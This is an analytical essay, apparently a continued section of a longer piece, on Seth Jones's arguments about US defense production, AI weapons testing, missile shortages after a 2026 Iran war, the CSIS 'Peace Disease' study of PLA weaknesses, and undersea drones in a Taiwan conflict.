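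Jones told Byman and colleagues that this raises ethical questions about treating companies as combatants and about how much power they should have over targeting information, but he proposed no rule. Taiwanese officials worry about Musk's investments in China, so they have talked to Amazon about its rival satellite network. Ukraine has since had another reminder of the risk of relying on one supplier. An October 2026 headline on Defense One's *Podcasts* (2026) page refers to "Ukraine’s Starlink outage" and to experts who expect the US space industry to suffer for it.

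Adversaries can also get commercial technology. Jones said it would be "very difficult to police" sales to hostile states or armed groups, especially of software and by companies outside the United States and Europe. In his brief, he gives the example of researchers at Chinese military institutions who built a tool for information operations on Llama, an AI model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. Jones also calls commercial innovation a major American advantage in the brief. That can be true even if adversaries have access to the same technology, provided the advantage goes to whoever uses a new product first. This strengthens the case for adopting technology quickly, but it also means that each lead will be short.

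### Less time for testing

Faster buying may also leave too little time to find out whether an AI system is reliable. To show with 95 percent confidence that a target-recognition program makes fewer than one mistake per thousand objects, engineers need about 3,000 independent trials, even if the program makes no mistakes in any of them. A program that made exactly one mistake per thousand would still get through 3,000 trials without a mistake about 5 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. A program that recognizes trucks in Ukrainian fields may do badly with ships in Pacific haze, or with trucks under a new kind of camouflage. If engineers update the program every few weeks, as Ukraine's do, they have to repeat at least some of the testing each time.

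How far this counts against Jones depends on which delays the Pentagon cuts. Waiting months for a lawyer to approve a meeting, or for next year's budget, does not make a weapon safer, and a company that got its contract sooner could use the time for testing. Most of Jones's specific remedies target delays like these, but his general language is less careful. According to the Quillette reviewer, he borrows the naval historian Andrew Gordon's contrast between "rat-catchers", who cut regulatory corners to win wars, and "regulators". Testing is easy to cut because it comes late in a program and a missed deadline is more visible than a fault nobody tested for. Replicator's users were still listing faults after delivery. Faults do little harm when soldiers find them in an exercise, but a faulty weapon that picks its own targets could do a great deal of harm in combat before anyone noticed.

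Jones doesn't answer this objection in the brief or in his 2025 interviews with Byman and the ANU National Security College. His demand that technology fit a military plan concerns a weapon's usefulness, not its reliability. Buzzard has part of an answer. He wants the United States to test equipment with Ukraine and treat battlefield data as a strategic resource. That would give American engineers some of the rapid feedback that makes Ukraine's speed tolerable, though mostly from a land war in Europe. He concedes that peacetime can't reproduce Ukraine's urgency.

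Jones also does not discuss human control of weapons in the brief or in either interview. He mentions "human review" once in the brief, for AI that sifts data for influence operations. In a chapter of *War and the Modern Battlefield* written with Byman and Sofia Triana, he supports targeting procedures that limit harm to civilians, but that passage is about irregular wars in general, not AI. Eliot Cohen, another CSIS scholar, raises the issue in his introduction to the Jones and Daniels volume. He writes that automatic target recognition and rapid data processing let Israel carry out far more strikes in Gaza and Lebanon than it otherwise could have. He adds that AI's growing role in battlefield decisions affects how much control people have over combat, but does not say how much they should keep.

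## AI and autonomous systems in a war over Taiwan, the argument in 2026

American missile stocks were already low when the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. Iran retaliated across the region and closed the Strait of Hormuz. China reportedly pushed Iran into talks just before an April 8 ceasefire, according to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), but the ceasefire did not settle the conflict.

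In the first four weeks of the Iran war, the United States fired 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles, about a quarter of its stock, according to Washington Post figures cited in RSN's *Trump Is Putting America’s Weaknesses on Display*. The Navy budgeted for only 72 new ones in 2025. At that rate, replacing the missiles fired would take almost 12 years (850 ÷ 72 ≈ 11.8), though Congress can pay for more. The Army fired its entire stock of PrSMs, a ground-launched precision missile, according to CFR's *The Iran War’s Hard Lessons*.

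In a March interview, NatSec Matters' *Off-Ramp or Escalator* (2026), Jones called American strikes on Iran "deeply impressive" but said they had drained missiles that every US war plan needs, above all the plan for China. He also worried about the supply of THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles. He estimated that the United States had fired well over a quarter of them during a few days of operations in 2025. The Army has only eight THAAD batteries, and the radar of at least one had since been hit. Jones questioned how the United States could expect to deter an adversary with empty stocks.

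Jones wanted Congress to treat the extra war funding as money for the industrial base. He did not conclude that the United States should hurry to end the war. He objected that the Pentagon had been signing "framework agreements" with missile makers instead of multiyear contracts. Those agreements don't commit the government to buy, so companies can't rely on them, least of all the small firms that make rocket motors and castings. He also asked for cheaper alternatives to the most expensive missiles, while warning that modern war is "not just about drones".

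The Iran war affects Jones's case less directly than one might think from the totals. In the CSIS wargames, the US runs out of the anti-ship LRASM within a week, and Jones did not list that missile among the weapons used against Iran. The shortage he has warned about since 2023 existed before the war, which added shortages of land-attack missiles and of the interceptors that protect American bases. The war also made the problem public, since Chinese planners can now read estimates of US missile use in the newspapers. This may or may not make them bolder. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won’t undercut deterrence of China* takes the opposing view, arguing that the shortages need fixing quickly but are highly unlikely to make deterrence fail.

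In later articles, Jones moved from American stocks to the exposure of American forces. The Wall Street Journal (2026) summarized his August article, "America's Military Is Dangerously Exposed", as arguing that the Iran war proves this exposure and that China poses a greater threat. An April *New York Times* article by Byman and Jones, listed by the Hoover Institution, has a more hopeful headline, "Iran Resisted a Powerful Attacker. Taiwan Can, Too."

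Jones (2026), in *Taiwan Needs U.S. Arms Now*, counted $30 billion of approved arms that the United States had yet to deliver to Taiwan and another $14 billion package that it was holding back. Delivering all $44 billion at the current rate of $4 billion a year would take 11 years. The backlog includes Altius drones, from the same family as some that the United States bought for its own forces through the Replicator program.

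### What "peace disease" means

In *Peace Disease*, published in November 2026, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) ask whether the PLA could use its new equipment well in a war. Xi Jinping and Chinese analysts use the phrase "peace disease" for the corrosive effect of decades without fighting, according to 吳 (2026), in *美智庫細數中國6大軟肋 CSIS：解放軍「和平病」削弱實戰能力*, a Taiwanese news summary of the study.

Jones and his co-authors interviewed military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly, at sea, in the air or on land. Most did not want their names published. Their accounts are useful because they have watched Chinese crews at close quarters, which few analysts have. But they all come from places with reason to regard China as a possible enemy, and they saw those crews only in peacetime or in limited confrontations. A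 Japanese pilot who can judge how well a Chinese pilot flies still can't see from such encounters how a Chinese headquarters would behave after losing ten ships.

The central claim is that equipment and technology do not translate directly into military effectiveness. Training is the clearest example. China's air force last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967, and the study's Chinese sources, quoted by Ma (2026) in *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, complain of "nanny-style" pilot training and too little "smell of gunpowder". Exercises are often scripted, and one mistake can end a career, so officers have little reason to try anything difficult.

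Jones and colleagues find six weaknesses:

| Weakness | What could go wrong in wartime |
|---|---|
| Command | Commanders share authority with political commissars, which could cause confusion and slow decisions; purges have removed many senior officers |
| Power projection and logistics | Few overseas bases and limited air and sea transport make it hard to sustain operations far from China |
| Undersea warfare | The navy has been slow to develop modern ways of finding and countering submarines |
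| Joint warfighting | The services have new joint commands but may still struggle to fight together |
| Dynamic targeting | Forces may be slow to find and hit targets they did not plan for |
| Corruption | Weapons may be defective, and training and maintenance records false |

In a war over Taiwan, the PLA's weaknesses in command and joint warfighting would matter much more than its limits on power projection. Those limits apply mainly outside the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines and Borneo. Taiwan is close to the Chinese mainland, so poor long-range logistics would do little to stop a landing there. But a landing needs ships, aircraft, missiles and troops to arrive in the right order, and the PLA, which has never done this under fire, could easily get it wrong.

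Three months earlier, Thomas Shugart had warned against reading too much into such weaknesses. In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, Shugart (2026) was answering Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who argued that China cannot conquer Taiwan and won't be able to soon. Blair considered a shortage of landing ships China's biggest problem. Shugart replied that the PLA has practiced launching amphibious armored vehicles directly from modified civilian ferries and has built floating bridges for unloading ships where there is no port. He argued more generally that doubting whether China would succeed is different from being confident that it would fail.

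*Peace Disease* mostly avoids Blair's mistake. Jones and his co-authors write that the PLA "could" or "likely" would struggle, but they call China a formidable challenge and say it has improved almost across the board. They add that any military, including America's, would have serious trouble in a war with a major power. A reader who remembers only the study's title could still make Blair's mistake. Shugart and Jones are close on policy, since Shugart thinks deterrence can succeed if the United States, Taiwan and their allies invest urgently enough.

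### Moving targets and military AI

Dynamic targeting means striking targets that nobody planned for. A planned strike on an airfield can use coordinates that analysts checked months earlier. In a dynamic strike on a ship or a mobile missile launcher, the attacker has to find the target, identify it, pass its position to a weapon, hit it and check the result, all before it moves too far. Ma reports that the people interviewed for *Peace Disease* thought China's air force was far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones.

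A simple calculation shows why delay is so costly. A ship traveling at 30 knots in an unknown direction could be anywhere inside a circle that grows as the attacker waits:

- after 10 minutes, a radius of 5 nautical miles and an area of about 79 square nautical miles
- after 30 minutes, a radius of 15 nautical miles and an area of about 707 square nautical miles

If the delay triples, the area to search becomes nine times as large. A missile with its own seeker can search some of that area, and a satellite or drone that keeps watching the ship removes much of the problem. Moving helps more against an enemy that is slow to find things again, which is a good reason for the mobile, dispersed US forces that *Wartime Footing* (Jones, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) recommended in June.

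AI could shorten the delay because software can pick a ship out of thousands of satellite images much faster than a person can. Jones and his co-authors mention AI once in the executive summary of *Peace Disease*, where they write that China is devoting significant resources to AI, quantum and other technologies. They add that technology does not directly make a force effective.

*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines thousands of procurement requests that the PLA published over three years. The PLA wants AI that can track vessels, steer uncrewed vehicles, coordinate drone swarms and identify targets on land, at sea and in space. Many of the requests set short deadlines, which lets the PLA try many fairly cheap projects and keep the ones that work. The PLA is also asking for software to help commanders make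 decisions, partly because China's leaders do not trust their own chain of command.

This evidence challenges the main claim of *Peace Disease*. Unlike a destroyer, which needs a good crew, decision software is supposed to make up for a mediocre one. If it works, China could use it to reduce the weaknesses in command and dynamic targeting that Jones and his co-authors describe.

So far the evidence shows what the PLA wants and how fast it is experimenting, but much less about what works. A procurement request is further from a working weapon than Replicator's unfilled orders were. The Georgetown researchers also point out that military AI needs data that isn't on the internet, such as the electronic signatures of enemy radars, and that the PLA lacks much of it. Its inexperience therefore limits its software as well as its officers. Jones's claim probably holds for the next few years, but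 it is less certain for AI than for ships and tanks.

### Cheap drones under the sea

The most concrete proposal in *Peace Disease* is for the United States and its allies to build relatively cheap unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs) faster. *Peace Disease* calls anti-submarine warfare (finding and destroying submarines) an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy. The United States and its allies have long had an advantage under the sea, and UUVs would add to their numbers there.

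Jones and colleagues list six tasks for unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs). In a war over Taiwan, they would fit together roughly as follows. UUVs collecting intelligence could wait near Chinese ports and report when ships leave. Others could lay mines along the routes to the landing beaches or carry explosives to attack ships. UUVs equipped for electronic warfare would confuse the sensors and radios that the Chinese fleet uses to respond. Others could help clear Chinese mines from the approaches to Taiwan's harbors, and cargo versions could bring supplies past a blockade.

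China's navy struggles to find large submarines and would probably struggle more with many small uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs). Every false alarm would take up a helicopter or frigate that the landing force needs elsewhere, and the navy would still have to keep looking for American submarines. If it did find a UUV, the United States would lose a cheap machine and no crew.

The authors call the result "precise mass", the use of large numbers of inexpensive, accurate and technologically advanced weapons together. They want expensive weapons to support the cheap ones. Some invented odds show when the cheap ones are worth buying:

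- 10 expensive weapons, each with a 50 percent chance of disabling a ship, disable 5 ships on average
- 100 cheap weapons, each with a 5 percent chance, also disable 5 ships on average

The cheap weapons are the better buy only if each costs less than a tenth as much as an expensive one, including the cost of getting it to the fight. They also tend to share software and sensors, so a single countermeasure could defeat most of them at once. A mixed force protects against this and lets cheap vehicles support submarines and LRASMs, much as Clark proposed for Replicator. *Wartime Footing* ranks the same "high-low mix" of submarines and UUVs first among its five priorities for industry. AI appears only in the fifth, a catch-all that also covers quantum, space and cyber warfare.

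*Wartime Footing*, which Jones co-wrote, builds on Hellscape, a US Indo-Pacific Command concept for attacking an invasion fleet with huge numbers of underwater, surface and aerial drones. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads the command, said he wanted to make Chinese forces "utterly miserable for a month" to gain time for everything else (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger*, 2026). A month is long enough for ships and submarines to arrive from elsewhere, but far too short for factories that need 18 to 24 months to build a missile.

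The plan would deter by denial if Chinese leaders concluded that too few troops would get across the strait. Mines suit this well because an invader who suspects a minefield has to slow down and sweep it, even if it contains only a few mines. But Beijing would have to believe that the UUVs exist and work, so the United States could not keep them as secret as it kept much of Replicator.

China's weakness under the sea may not last. In his March 2026 testimony, *Statement for the Record*, Erickson predicted that Chinese submarines would get better at anti-submarine warfare over the next several years and said that China's stock of undersea drones was growing rapidly. Jones and his co-authors, who thank Erickson for suggesting documents, also note that the Chinese navy is working on the problem. Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony*, describes China's smaller, cheaper undersea vehicles as China's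 version of precise mass. Chinese analysts have also studied the sea drones that Ukraine used against Russia and praised their low cost, according to China Brief's *PLA Insights from Ukraine’s Asymmetric USV Operations*. The American lead therefore depends less on having undersea drones than on China's difficulty in finding them.

### Getting the drones to Taiwan

Pacific distances are as much of a problem for small underwater drones as for small aerial ones. At an assumed 4 miles an hour, one would need about 17 days to cover the 1,600 miles from Guam, if its batteries lasted. By then the landing would probably have succeeded or failed.

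Jones answers this objection in *Wartime Footing*, where he and his co-authors call for cheap weapons that US forces can place in or near the battle area before a war. A UUV already in the strait doesn't need long range or high speed. It only has to be able to wait, and a submarine or large drone could deliver more of them.

The next difficulty is where to keep them. Japan and the Philippines would have to agree to host them, and their bases are within reach of Chinese missiles. Jones told NatSec Matters that the Iran war had shown US bases to be big targets and that China has "infinitely better" long-range weapons than Iran. Taiwan is the obvious place, but the backlog of undelivered arms raises doubts about delivery. Pre-positioning makes sense for mines and short-range vehicles, provided the United States sends them before a crisis begins.

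### Faster weapons and the risk of escalation

In *China's AI Arsenal*, the Georgetown researchers worry that the PLA will use AI in place of experienced officers and trust it too much. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over such systems, though that phrase can be read in many ways. Some of the Chinese software would draw on public data, such as social media posts and commercial satellite images. An enemy could feed the software false signals, and a commander who believed it might then fire in response to an attack that wasn't happening. If two such systems were reacting to each other, people would have even less time to check.

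One of Jones's recommendations could make this worse. *Peace Disease* calls for aggressive attacks on PLA networks in wartime, to create uncertainty and set commanders against commissars. An officer who has lost contact with his superiors may freeze, as intended, but he may also hand more decisions to a machine or fire his missiles while he still can. *Peace Disease* limits the proposal to wartime, which lowers the risk that such attacks start a war but not the risk that they make one worse.

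Erickson writes that a credible nuclear force at sea may make Beijing more confident that it can manage American intervention. A swarm of American UUVs hunting Chinese attack submarines could come across a submarine that carries nuclear missiles, and Beijing could mistake that for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. A UUV that picks its own targets would also have to tell a civilian ferry full of tanks from one full of passengers. In the executive summary of *Wartime Footing*, Jones and his co-authors propose massive numbers of uncrewed systems but don't discuss who would authorize their attacks or how to keep them from escalating a war.

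### Weak officers and busy factories

*Peace Disease* contradicts Jones's earlier work less than it seems to. In 2024 he argued against the comforting belief that China's armed forces were overrated, and *Peace Disease*, published two years later, is a long study of their faults. But Jones and Palmer had already listed corruption and inexperience among China's problems, and a weak Chinese officer corps would not replenish American missile stocks or reduce the number of Chinese ships to sink.

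The new study changes how much the production gap matters. If Chinese forces are slow to hit moving ships, more American ships and launchers will survive to fire what they have. If Chinese crews defend their ships badly, each LRASM will do more damage. Jones's comparisons of shipyards and output leave out these effects, so they probably overstate China's advantage in an actual war. But Ma notes that, according to the study, American forces also lack recent experience against a major power. A large stock of UUVs would be of little use to crews who had hardly practiced with them.

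Jones often cites Xi's order that the PLA be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, though the order does not mean Xi has decided to attack. A missile ordered in June 2026 would arrive between December 2027 and June 2028. New factories can do little to prepare American forces by 2027, but those forces could start planning to exploit Chinese weaknesses at once. Those weaknesses may fade as the PLA trains and its software improves, which makes slow American production a bigger problem.

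Some of these weaknesses could make China harder to deter. Deterrence by denial works only if Xi has a realistic idea of how an invasion would go. According to *Peace Disease*, PLA officers may be falsifying training certificates, maintenance records and proficiency reports, and Xi may be replacing purged commanders with loyal ones. Such a military would fight worse than it appears on paper, and its officers might not tell him.
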